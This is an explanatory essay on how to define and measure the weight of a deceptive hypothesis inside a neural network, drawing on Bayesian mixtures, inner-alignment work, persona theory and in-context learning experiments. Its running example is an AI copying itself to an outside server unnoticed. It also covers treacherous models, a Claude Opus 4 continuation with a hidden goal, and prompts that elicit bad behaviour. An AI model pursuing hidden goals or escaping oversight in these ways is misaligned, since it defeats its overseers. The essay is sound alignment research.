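# What could count as the weight of a hypothesis inside a neural network

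## Posterior weights, neural networks and the idea of a low-weight deceptive hypothesis

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior weight of a hypothesis is the probability that a reasoner gives it after seeing the evidence. To predict something, the reasoner collects the prediction of every hypothesis and averages them, counting each in proportion to its weight. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a body of data. Nothing in that description mentions hypotheses. (Engineers call the parameters "weights" too, which is an unlucky coincidence: a posterior weight is a probability attached to a hypothesis, and no single parameter is one.)

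AI safety researchers often describe neural networks in Bayesian terms. One of their worries is a deceptive hypothesis, meaning a policy that acts as its developers want during training but pursues another goal when it judges that it can. In these terms, a network might hold such a hypothesis at a low weight, say one per cent. Bayesian inference defines this weight exactly, and whether any measurable quantity in a network could be that one per cent depends on the role the weight plays there.

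### The weighted average

Each hypothesis $h$ starts with a prior probability $P(h)$, fixed before the data arrive. Its likelihood $P(D\mid h)$ is the probability that it gave to the data $D$ that then came in. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(D\mid h')}$$

The prediction for an output $y$ on a new input $x$ is then a mixture, a weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

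$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P_h(y\mid x)$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members each hold a theory of the world. Averaging the theories amounts to a vote, with equal weights if all the theories fit the data equally well and more weight for the more plausible ones if they don't.

Now take two hypotheses about how an AI system will act, an honest one with a prior of 0.99 and a deceptive one with 0.01. They give the same probability to everything that happens in training, since that is where the deceptive policy behaves well. The likelihoods cancel, and after a million training examples the posterior still stands at 0.99 and 0.01. Then comes one input on which they differ: the system has a chance to copy itself to an outside server unnoticed. Suppose the honest hypothesis gives that act a probability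 of 0.001 and the deceptive one 0.9. The mixture gives

$$0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.9=0.00999,$$

or about 1%, ten times the figure for the honest hypothesis alone. Most of it (0.009) comes from the hypothesis with a hundredth of the weight.

If the act happens, the posterior probability of the deceptive hypothesis rises to 0.009/0.00999, about 0.90. If the system leaves the server alone, the posterior falls to about 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, the update is an addition. The log-odds of deceptive against honest (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) start at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60. The act is 900 times as probable under the deceptive hypothesis as under the honest one, which adds ln 900 = 6.80. The sum is 2.20, or odds of about nine to one.

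Training data could not separate an honest hypothesis from a deceptive one that agrees with it on everything in training. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations, the posterior settles on the true theory, provided that the theory had some prior probability and that no two theories give the same distribution over the observations. The honest and deceptive hypotheses break the second condition. In the formula, the log-ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows with each observation by the average amount by which the two disagree (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero here.

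Averaging also distinguishes a posterior from a ranking of hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that an action will do harm. A reasoner who averages over them reports a substantial chance of harm, while one who settles on a single explanation has to choose arbitrarily and reports either near-certain harm or none.

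### Five tests for a candidate weight

The definition yields five tests for any quantity in a network that someone proposes as the weight of a hypothesis.

1. The components have names. Before measuring anything, the investigator writes down what each component is, at least as a probability for each output on the inputs of interest. The 0.01 in the example has no consequences until the 0.001 and the 0.9 are on the table beside it.
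2. The weights are never negative, and they sum to one. If the deceptive component goes from 0.01 to 0.03, the others together lose 0.02. A quantity that can rise for all components at once may measure something real, but it does not measure a share.
3. The output is the average of the components' output probabilities. With weight $w$ on the deceptive component, the example's harmful act has probability $0.001+0.899w$. An average also never leaves the range of the things averaged, so if both components gave some output 0.001 and the network gave it 0.2, no choice of weights could repair the account.
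4. Evidence moves the weights by the likelihood ratio. An observation 900 times as probable under one component as under the other adds 6.80 to the log-odds between them, wherever they stood before. An observation equally probable under both adds nothing.
5. Intervention has the effect that the formula predicts. Setting the deceptive weight to zero by hand should bring the harmful act down to 0.001; doubling the weight to 0.02 should bring it up to 0.019.

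Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Any list of positive numbers passes the second test once each number is divided by the total, so shares that sum to one are weak evidence by themselves. The fourth test is much harder, and applying it requires first settling what would count as evidence, which depends on what the hypotheses are about.

### Networks, sources and mechanisms

A one per cent weight on deception could be a claim about any of three collections of things, which are easy to confuse.

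It could be about the networks that training might have produced. Training starts from random parameters, so the same data and procedure could have produced many different networks. The talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers these possible networks. It defines a deceptively aligned model as one that looks aligned in training because it is actively trying to look aligned, and points out that behaviour in training cannot distinguish such a model from a sincere one. Which of them appears must then depend on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The talk cites work by Mingard and colleagues as evidence on those biases. They compared the probability that gradient descent (the usual training procedure) ends at a given solution with the probability that randomly drawn parameters give that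 solution, counting only draws that perform well, and found the two fairly similar. If that holds generally, a training run is something like a single draw from a Bayesian posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also considers the networks training might have produced when it proves a bound on the "training-time mass" of dangerous predictors.

On this reading, a weight of one per cent means that one training run in a hundred would produce a deceptive network. Nobody could find that number by examining a single network, because that network is either deceptive or not. If it is deceptive, the harmful act in the example has a probability of 0.9, not 0.00999.

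The weights could also belong to hypotheses about who or what wrote the current text. A language model learns to predict how documents continue, and that depends on who is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chatbot's answers come from a model simulating one character, the Assistant, out of the many it learned to simulate from its training texts. In their view, later training on sample dialogues raises the weight of hypotheses about the Assistant that predict the desired reply and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas, which the conversation itself then conditions further. They argue that prompts showing a model dozens of examples of an Assistant complying with harmful requests break its safeguards because the examples are overwhelming evidence about what sort of character is speaking.

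A weight of this kind can change with every sentence while the network's parameters stay the same. For example, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned aim in writing about AI. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged that goal, and think the model selected a fitting character from its training text. The weight on a scheming author was presumably high for that text, but this doesn't show what the weight had been a moment earlier, or that training had produced a scheming network. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether a network might have some agency of its own outside the persona. A distribution over personas could not settle that, because such an agent would not be one of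 the personas.

Finally, the weight could range over mechanisms inside one fixed network, where a mechanism is a part of the computation that produces an identifiable behaviour. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) claims in its subtitle that a language model's policy "secretly contains internal policies". A weight of 1% on the deceptive hypothesis would then mean that, on a given input, the deceptive mechanism supplies 1% of the output distribution and the honest mechanism supplies the other 99%. This is the most natural reading of the claim that a network "holds" a hypothesis at low weight, but it has the least theory behind it, because people don't ordinarily have probabilities over mechanisms as they do over training runs and authors.

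The collections are related. A network that infers who is writing must use some mechanism to do it, so a weight over sources could be measurable inside the network. But that would have to be shown for the case at hand, and a bound on the share of dangerous networks does not bound the weight of a hypothesis inside any one network.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector passes through the network's layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position in the text.

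Every layer has two parts, each of which takes the current stream as input and adds its output to it. A feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions and consists of several heads working in parallel. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a head by the matrices it applies. Two of these matrices produce "queries" and "keys", and the match between the query at one position and the key at another gives a score for how strongly the first attends to the second. A softmax (the function given below) turns these scores into shares that sum to one. A third matrix produces the "values", the content that the head moves, and a fourth writes the result back into the stream. In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so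 only the last position has access to the whole text.

After the final layer the network multiplies the stream at that last position by one more matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score $L_t$ for token $t$ as the next one. The softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{L_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{L_s}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits carry meaning, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) stresses. With two possible outputs, the difference between their logits is the log-odds between them. This is a different quantity from the log-odds between hypotheses, although both are on the same scale. In the running example, the harmful act has a probability of 0.00999, which corresponds to a logit difference of −4.60.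 The log-odds between the two hypotheses are also −4.60, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. If the deceptive policy gave the act a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the logit difference would be −5.11, while the weights of the hypotheses would not change.

Because the stream is a running sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum with one term for every head and every MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this to measure what each part contributes directly to a prediction. Most models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, which the analyst has to account for. A transformer therefore adds the contributions of its parts before the softmax, whereas a mixture averages the probabilities that its hypotheses assign.

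### The learner with an explicit list

A transformer's design includes no list of hypotheses. The talk of deceptive hypotheses with weights owes much to a learner that does keep one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that learns to act as a demonstrator would, for instance a human expert, in a world that never resets, so that a single mistake may be beyond repair. The imitator has a finite or countable set $\Pi$ of policies that the demonstrator might be following. Each policy $\pi$ has a prior weight $w(\pi)>0$, and the weights sum to one. In one version $\Pi$ contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. To get the posterior weight at step $t$, the imitator multiplies the prior weight by a likelihood $\ell_t(\pi)$ and rescales:

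$$w_t(\pi)=\frac{w(\pi)\,\ell_t(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'\in\Pi}w(\pi')\,\ell_t(\pi')}$$

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities the policy assigned to each action the demonstrator chose before step $t$. The formula leaves out the imitator's own actions because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

The imitator ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any policy in this top set gives, rather than the weighted average. When the policies in the set disagree, these minimums sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

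The running example shows the effect if its two hypotheses are models of the demonstrator and $\alpha$ is 0.005. The deceptive model has a weight of 0.01, so it is in the top set. On the critical input, the imitator gives each act the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign to it. The harmful act gets 0.001, the smaller of 0.001 and 0.9, and the harmless alternative gets 0.1, the smaller of 0.999 and 0.1. The remaining probability is 0.899, so the imitator asks for help about nine times in ten. If the demonstrator then does the harmless thing, the deceptive model's weight falls to about 0.001, which is below the threshold, and the model drops out of the set.

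A hypothesis with very low weight can therefore have a large effect here, but only by blocking. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models of her and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. At step 1,000, its top models gave one choice probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and it used 0.11. The model that gave 0.11 included a value for one of the client's preferences with a posterior of about $2^{-22}$, or one in four million. That model would have made no visible difference to an average. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator needed 487 queries on average, and no client ever quit.

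The general guarantees are weaker than the simulation might suggest. The true demonstrator stays in the top set throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. This lower bound is over 99% if the prior weight is 0.99, but only 50% if it is 0.01. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities is at most $|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w(\pi^d)+12)$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, so queries become rarer over time. In the two-model example, this bound is about 580 million, although a single query is usually enough.

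The post that announced the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, introduced the question of deception. If $\Pi$ contains many kinds of programs, some may be optimisers with goals of their own, which predict the demonstrator perfectly to gain weight and then make one false prediction at a moment they choose. The discussion under the post calls these treacherous models, and much of it is about the ratio of the probability of treachery to the probability of the truth. One commenter said it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be around $2^{100}$, and a number of queries proportional to it would be infeasible. The reply was that a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also decide when to betray it, so the honest part alone ought to be simpler. The commenter objected that a part can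 be longer than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. Both sides were guessing at the numbers of bits, but the quantity they were guessing at is well defined, because the set of programs and the prior over them determine it completely.

The weight is well defined for this learner because its designers write down the policies and their priors, every policy assigns a probability to every action, and the update rule is Bayes' rule by construction. The weighted average also exists, and the proofs use such averages even though the imitator acts on the minimum. To find the effect of a policy's weight, one can delete the policy, rescale the other weights and compute the result. The learner's main weakness is the assumption that the true demonstrator is in $\Pi$. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects that an exact model of a human brain would be one among at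 least $10^{100}$ candidates. If the true demonstrator were not in $\Pi$, the weights would still sum to one, but they would only rank wrong models against each other.

Applying the idea to neural networks requires a substitute for the list of hypotheses, and it is disputed whether training resembles keeping many hypotheses or searching for a single best one. The *Prospectus* describes the obvious substitute. Where a Bayesian would take the hundred most probable hypotheses, someone who trains networks could run the training a hundred times from different starting points and act only when all the results agree. These hundred networks have no posterior weights. Counting the deceptive ones would give a frequency, but according to the *Prospectus*, the runs would probably be far from independent, and nearly all the doubt would be about the training method as a whole. A one per cent chance of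 deception could then fairly describe an observer's doubt about the method, even though the hundred runs would most likely contain either no deceptive networks or a hundred.

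## Fix the components and estimate their weights from the outputs

Suppose a language model misbehaves in 1% of its replies. We can describe it as a mixture of a component that always misbehaves, with a weight of 0.01, and one that never does, with a weight of 0.99. We get the same 1% if the bad component misbehaves half the time and has a weight of 0.02, or if it misbehaves 2% of the time and has a weight of 0.5. Two people who give the bad component weights of 0.01 and 0.5 may therefore agree completely about the model and differ only in the components they chose.

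Once both components have names, the weight follows from simple arithmetic. If the network gives an act the probability $p$, the bad component gives it $b$ and the good one $g$, then the weight of the bad component is

$$w=\frac{p-g}{b-g}.$$

In the running example, $p$ is 0.00999, $b$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.001, so $w$ is 0.01. If the deceptive policy would act on only half of its opportunities, $b$ is 0.5 and the same measured $p$ gives a weight of 0.018. If $b$ is still 0.9 but the honest policy would do the act by mistake with probability 0.005, the weight is 0.0056.

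Longer stretches of behaviour can help to choose between descriptions. Suppose that one component governs a whole conversation. The three descriptions of the 1% model then disagree about the second reply:

| Bad component | Weight | One bad reply | Two bad replies in a row | Second reply bad, given that the first was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always misbehaves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| misbehaves half the time | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
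| misbehaves 2% of the time | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

This works only if the component persists across replies. If the model drew a component independently for each reply, two consecutive bad replies would have a probability of 0.0001 in every row of the table, and no number of replies could distinguish the descriptions.

Even when only one component is named, the outputs set an upper bound on its weight $w$. The network must give every output at least $w$ times the probability that the component gives it, so $w$ cannot exceed the smallest ratio of the network's probability to the component's. If the component always misbehaves, its weight can be at most the probability that the network misbehaves $n$ times in a row, for any $n$. For a network that misbehaves independently in 1% of its replies, this bound is $0.01^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so a component that always misbehaves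 can have no weight. The lower bound is zero for any component, because the unnamed remainder could account for everything the network does.

### Good and bad parts of a language model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, base a theorem on a decomposition of this kind. They assume that every sentence has a score $B$ between −1 and +1 for some kind of behaviour, politeness for instance. They then write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

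$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Such a decomposition always exists. Wolf and colleagues write the model as a mixture with one component per source of training text, then sort the sources into a well-behaved group and an ill-behaved one. The total weight of the ill-behaved group is $\alpha$, so it depends on the sorting. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the threshold of Cohen and colleagues' imitator.) If abusive sources have a combined weight of 0.01 and curt ones 0.04, then $\alpha$ for impoliteness is 0.01 if the curt sources count as well-behaved and 0.05 if they count as ill-behaved.

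Three numbers describe the decomposition:

- $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any prompt.
- $\beta$ is a lower bound on how quickly text tells the components apart. In text drawn from $P_-$, each further sentence is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than $\beta$.
- $\gamma$ is a negative number, and the average score of the ill-behaved component is at most $\gamma$ after any prompt whatsoever.

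The condition on $\gamma$ rules out most descriptions of the 1% model. If a bad reply scores −1 and a good one +1, the component that always misbehaves averages −1, the one that misbehaves half the time averages 0, and the one that misbehaves 2% of the time averages +0.96. Only the first average is negative, so the theorem concerns models with a component that stays bad throughout a text. We can't tell whether a model has such a component from its rate of bad replies.

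A prompt $s$ changes the weights. The mixture is over whole texts, so the distribution over what comes next has the weight

$$\alpha(s)=\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

on the ill-behaved component. This is Bayes' rule with the prompt as the evidence, so $\alpha$ itself is the weight only for an empty prompt. Weights of this sort can move fast. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study models that learn from examples in their input, where the examples may come from several types of task, and find that the uncertainty due to this mixture of types shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

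Wolf and colleagues prove that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$|s|=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a weight of 0.01 gives a length of about four sentences, and a weight of one in a million gives about nine. Cutting the weight by a factor of ten thousand therefore adds fewer than five sentences. Doubling $\beta$ would halve the length in both cases. So if the decomposition holds, a low weight on bad behaviour is weak protection against someone who controls the prompt. Choosing the best of $n$ sampled replies adds only $(\ln n)/\beta$ to the length.

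The theorem assumes a value for $\alpha$, which is hard to measure. For models of the LLaMA family and behaviours such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30, which puts $\alpha$ between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a model, so they used a copy of the model with extra training on bad behaviour as a stand-in for $P_-$. They then fitted a line to the divergence between this copy and the ordinary chat model as the preceding text grew longer, and took $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from the line's starting value and $\beta$ from its slope.

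The starting value is an upper bound on the weight. Since $P$ is at least $\alpha P_-$ everywhere, the divergence of $P_-$ from $P$ cannot exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so a measured divergence of 18 means that this stand-in has a weight of at most $e^{-18}$. A different stand-in would give a different bound. The true weight could also be zero, because a separately trained copy may not be a component of the original. I would not rely much on these values of $\alpha$, though the observed behaviour did shift after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

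The experiments also suggest that a falling $\alpha$ may be misleading. The estimate of $\beta$ for the chat model was about five times the estimate for the model before it was trained on human preferences. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. These changes have opposite effects on the length given by the formula.

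### Two predictors with known outputs

The obvious remedy is to study tasks where both components are known exactly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they could calculate what an ideal strategy would predict. All the tasks require in-context learning, in which a network infers a rule from the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

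In the urn setting, a task is an urn with its own proportions of, say, eight types of ball. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from one urn and predicts the next. In the regression setting, a task is a list of coefficients $\mathbf{w}$. The network receives pairs of an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a noisy output $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and predicts the output for a new input. In the classification setting, the network receives noisy versions of labelled items, then another noisy version of one of those items, and predicts its label. Before training, Wurgaft and colleagues drew a fixed collection of $D$ tasks (item–label pairs, in classification) from a broad distribution. They varied $D$ from 4 to 4,096.

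Two Bayesian strategies are natural here. The memorising predictor $M$ assumes that the sequence comes from one of the $D$ tasks seen in training, and averages their predictions, weighting each task by how well it fits the sequence so far. The generalising predictor $G$ has a prior over the whole distribution from which the tasks came, so it can handle tasks that were not in training. In regression, $G$ is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting coefficients to noisy data, while $M$ averages its $D$ stored coefficient lists. In classification, $M$ ignores the labelled examples in the input and compares the query with the stored items. $G$ compares the query with the labelled examples and copies the label of whichever it resembles.

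A small case shows how outputs yield a weight. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and everything else is blue. The network sees six red balls and four blue. The first urn makes this sequence 16 times as probable as the second, so $M$ gives it a posterior probability of 16/17 and predicts red with probability 0.765. $G$ starts from a uniform prior over proportions, which amounts to adding one to each count, and predicts red with probability 7/12, or 0.583. If the network gives red a probability of 0.65, the weight on $M$ is

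$$\frac{0.650-0.583}{0.765-0.583}\approx 0.37.$$

Estimating the weight requires dividing by the difference between the two predictors' outputs. When the predictors nearly agree, a small error in measuring the network's output becomes a large error in the weight. When they agree exactly, the weight has no effect on the output, so it cannot be estimated from it. An honest and a deceptive policy that behave alike in training agree on every training input, so the network's outputs on those inputs cannot be used to estimate the weight.

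Wurgaft and colleagues summarised many such comparisons in a relative distance. With $h$ for the network and $d$ for a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions, it is

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a network that matches $G$ and 1 for one that matches $M$. They used mean squared error in regression and a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other settings. With squared error, a network that outputs exactly $wM+(1-w)G$ has a relative distance of exactly $w$. But a network that is far from both predictors, and equally far from each, scores 0.5 as well. The measure assumes that the network lies on the line between them. Where it lay beyond either end, which happened occasionally, they set the value to 0 or 1.

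The maps of relative distance show two regions with a fairly sharp boundary. Networks trained on few tasks behave like $M$, and those trained on many tasks behave like $G$. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first behaves like $G$, then drifts towards $M$ with more training and gets worse at new tasks. This loss of ability is called transient generalisation.

### The log-odds formula

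To explain the boundary, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between two hypotheses, $M$ and $G$. They start from the usual Bayesian log-odds of $M$ against $G$, which is a likelihood term plus a prior term, and alter both terms to suit neural networks.

The likelihood term depends on the loss, the average negative log-probability that a predictor assigns to the training data. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be the loss of $G$ minus the loss of $M$. After $N$ samples, a Bayesian's log-odds would shift by $N\,\Delta L(D)$ in favour of $M$. Networks learn less from each sample as training goes on, and their loss typically falls as a power law in the amount of training, so the formula replaces $N$ with $cN^{1-a}$.

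The prior term is a penalty for complexity. An ideal measure of the complexity $K$ of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it, which nobody can compute in general. Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and stored data of each predictor with four standard programs and took the smallest result. Since $M$ needs a table of all its tasks, $K_M$ grows with $D$. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to $2^{-K^b}$, where $b$ adjusts how heavily the network penalises complexity. Together these give

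$$\eta(N,D)=cN^{1-a}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^b-K_G^b\big),$$

and the weight of the memorising predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. (The letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for what the paper calls $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to keep them apart from the quantities of Wolf and colleagues.) The predicted output is then the weighted average of $M$ and $G$.

Early in training $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the simpler $G$ has nearly all the weight. $M$ has the lower loss on the training tasks, however, so the loss term grows until it overtakes the penalty. The crossover comes where $\eta=0$, at

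$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^b-K_G^b\big)}{c\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-a)}.$$

For example, if $a$ were 0.5, doubling the quantity in brackets would quadruple the training needed. Adding tasks lengthens the table and reduces $M$'s advantage, so the training needed to reach the crossover should grow more than proportionally with $D$.

The formula's only free parameters are $a$, $b$ and $c$. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the values that brought its predictions closest to the transformers' outputs on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$, and kept the other 20% for checking. The same three values had to fit 11 training runs at every stage of training. The researchers repeated the fit for 72 such sets of runs, with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes. An earlier method, which fitted a separate weight for each combination of $N$ and $D$, would have needed more than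 900 numbers in many of the same cases.

The fit is very good, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variance that the predictions account for) of 0.97 in regression, an average agreement of 0.92 in classification and an average rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. The weights from the formula also correlate with the relative distances at 0.99 in regression, 0.98 in classification and 0.99 for urns. Widening the networks' feed-forward layers made them memorise more, and the formula reproduced this with a smaller $b$, which means a lighter penalty on complexity.

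### How much a good fit establishes

This result is much stronger than the trivial claim that some mixture describes the outputs, because Wurgaft and colleagues wrote down both components beforehand and a single weight had to account for a network's predictions on hundreds of sequences. For most of training, those predictions did not fall far from the line between $M$ and $G$, though they easily could have. The formula also predicted how the weight would change with further training, including on combinations held back from the fitting. This is therefore about as good a case as one could hope for on the tests of named components and averaged outputs.

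The comparison leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network. In three of the classification conditions, the formula gave memorising too little weight when there were few tasks, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the estimated code size of $G$ by five to correct this. Their model of the weights covers sequences from the training tasks, and they leave extending it to new tasks for future work. The high correlations with relative distance are also less independent than they look, because both quantities come from the same outputs.

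It is also hard to tell from these outputs how the network combines the predictors. In the urn example, averaging the probabilities with a weight of 0.37 gives red a probability of 0.650, while averaging the logits with the same weight would give 0.656. In regression, the network outputs a single number, so the test checks whether that number is an average of point estimates. A true mixture of two predictive distributions could have two peaks, which a single number would not show.

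I think the fitted weight differs from a posterior mainly in that it ignores the current input. The formula uses the same weight for every sequence a given network sees. A reasoner who was unsure whether to trust $M$ or $G$ would treat the sequence as evidence. The six red and four blue balls are nearly twice as probable under $G$ as under $M$, which would cut a weight of 0.37 on $M$ to 0.23 before the next prediction. The decomposition of Wolf and colleagues includes this kind of update, but the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues applies Bayes' rule across tasks within each predictor and leaves the balance between the predictors as training set it.

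Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. An exact Bayesian would count each sample in full ($a=0$) and use the complexity itself ($b=1$). When Wurgaft and colleagues removed these adjustments, the formula predicted that the networks would memorise much faster than they did, and it penalised complexity far too sharply.

Above all, they fitted everything to outputs, without access to the network's parameters. They state plainly that their account does not explain how a network weights the strategies when it makes a prediction. There might be a part that computes $M$, a part that computes $G$ and a number somewhere that balances them. But the weighted average can also be written as

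$$wM+(1-w)G=G+w(M-G).$$

The right-hand side has only one predictor, $G$, plus a partly developed correction. The two descriptions give identical outputs on every input, so no measurement of outputs could be evidence for one over the other.

### One solution, partly learned

For regression, there is some reason to take the right-hand side seriously. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied the same kind of regression task using kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Training adjusts only the coefficients of that sum, so no new internal circuits can form. The kernel models still generalised first and memorised later.

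This happens because the memorising solution is a sum of polynomial terms of increasing degree, and the kernel learns the low degrees first. With only the degree-one term, it uses the average of the training tasks. Learning the degree-three terms takes roughly $L^2d^2/2$ samples, where $L$ is the number of examples in the input and $d$ the number of coefficients in a task, and brings the predictor close to ridge regression, which is $G$. Terms of higher degree then pull the predictions towards the particular tasks in the training set. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution without its higher-degree terms. The kernel is therefore learning $M$ throughout, and its predictions come close to $G$ along the way.

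This method would still assign a weight to a machine of this kind. Suppose the machine has learned everything up to degree five and nothing beyond, and the degree-five terms make up 60% of the squared difference between $G$ and $M$. Its relative distance by the squared-error measure is then 0.6. Someone who believed in two competing strategies would report a 60% weight on memorising, although the machine contains no memorising strategy.

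This does not refute the fits of Wurgaft and colleagues, because Turnbull and Simon fit no curves of their own and their theory covers only in-context linear regression with normally distributed inputs, not urns or classification. But the two accounts predict different things. If a network learns the correction degree by degree, its outputs should leave the straight line between $G$ and $M$, with the degree-five terms nearly complete while the degree-seven terms are still missing. In an average of the two predictors, all the terms would grow at the same rate. Comparing the leftover errors in the regression fits could distinguish the two accounts.

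They also differ about what delays memorising. In the log-odds formula, the number of tasks matters because a longer table is more complex. Turnbull and Simon argue that the delay depends instead on how closely the statistics of the training tasks match those of draws from a normal distribution. They trained a fixed-feature network on just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and to spread equally in all directions. The network predicted new tasks almost perfectly and still had not memorised the four after a billion samples.

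Ordinary transformers showed a similar effect. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a normal distribution. With the usual value for a random set of that size, the network generalised and then memorised. Reducing the statistic to 30% of that value delayed memorising, and when it was zero, the network kept generalising for the whole run. Every set had 256 tasks for $M$ to store, so the length of the table is unlikely to explain the difference. The log-odds formula would have to explain it through the loss term, and nobody has checked whether it can.

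A weight that predicts a network's outputs almost perfectly may or may not correspond to separate parts inside it. Sometimes the parts do exist. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from random processes and traced four different subcircuits for four strategies, but they had to look inside the network to find them.

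## Measure contributions to the logits

A transformer is easiest to inspect at its last step, where each logit is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLPs. Logit attribution measures how much each part adds to the logit of each possible next token. If a deceptive mechanism consisted of certain heads and neurons, their combined contribution would be an obvious candidate for its weight.

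### The sum and its scale factor

Let $\mathbf{c}_i$ be the vector that part $i$ adds to the stream at the last position. The rescaling before the unembedding, called normalisation, mainly divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$, with the fixed multipliers of the normalisation folded in, the logit is, up to a constant,

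$$L_t=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i \mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{c}_i .$$

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) call each term of this sum the direct effect of a part. This effect leaves out everything later parts do in response to $\mathbf{c}_i$.

The scale factor depends on the whole stream, so removing one part changes the contributions of all the others. If a removal changes a head's direct effect by $\Delta d$ and the scale factor from $S$ to $S'$, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

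$$\Delta L_t=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L_t+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d .$$

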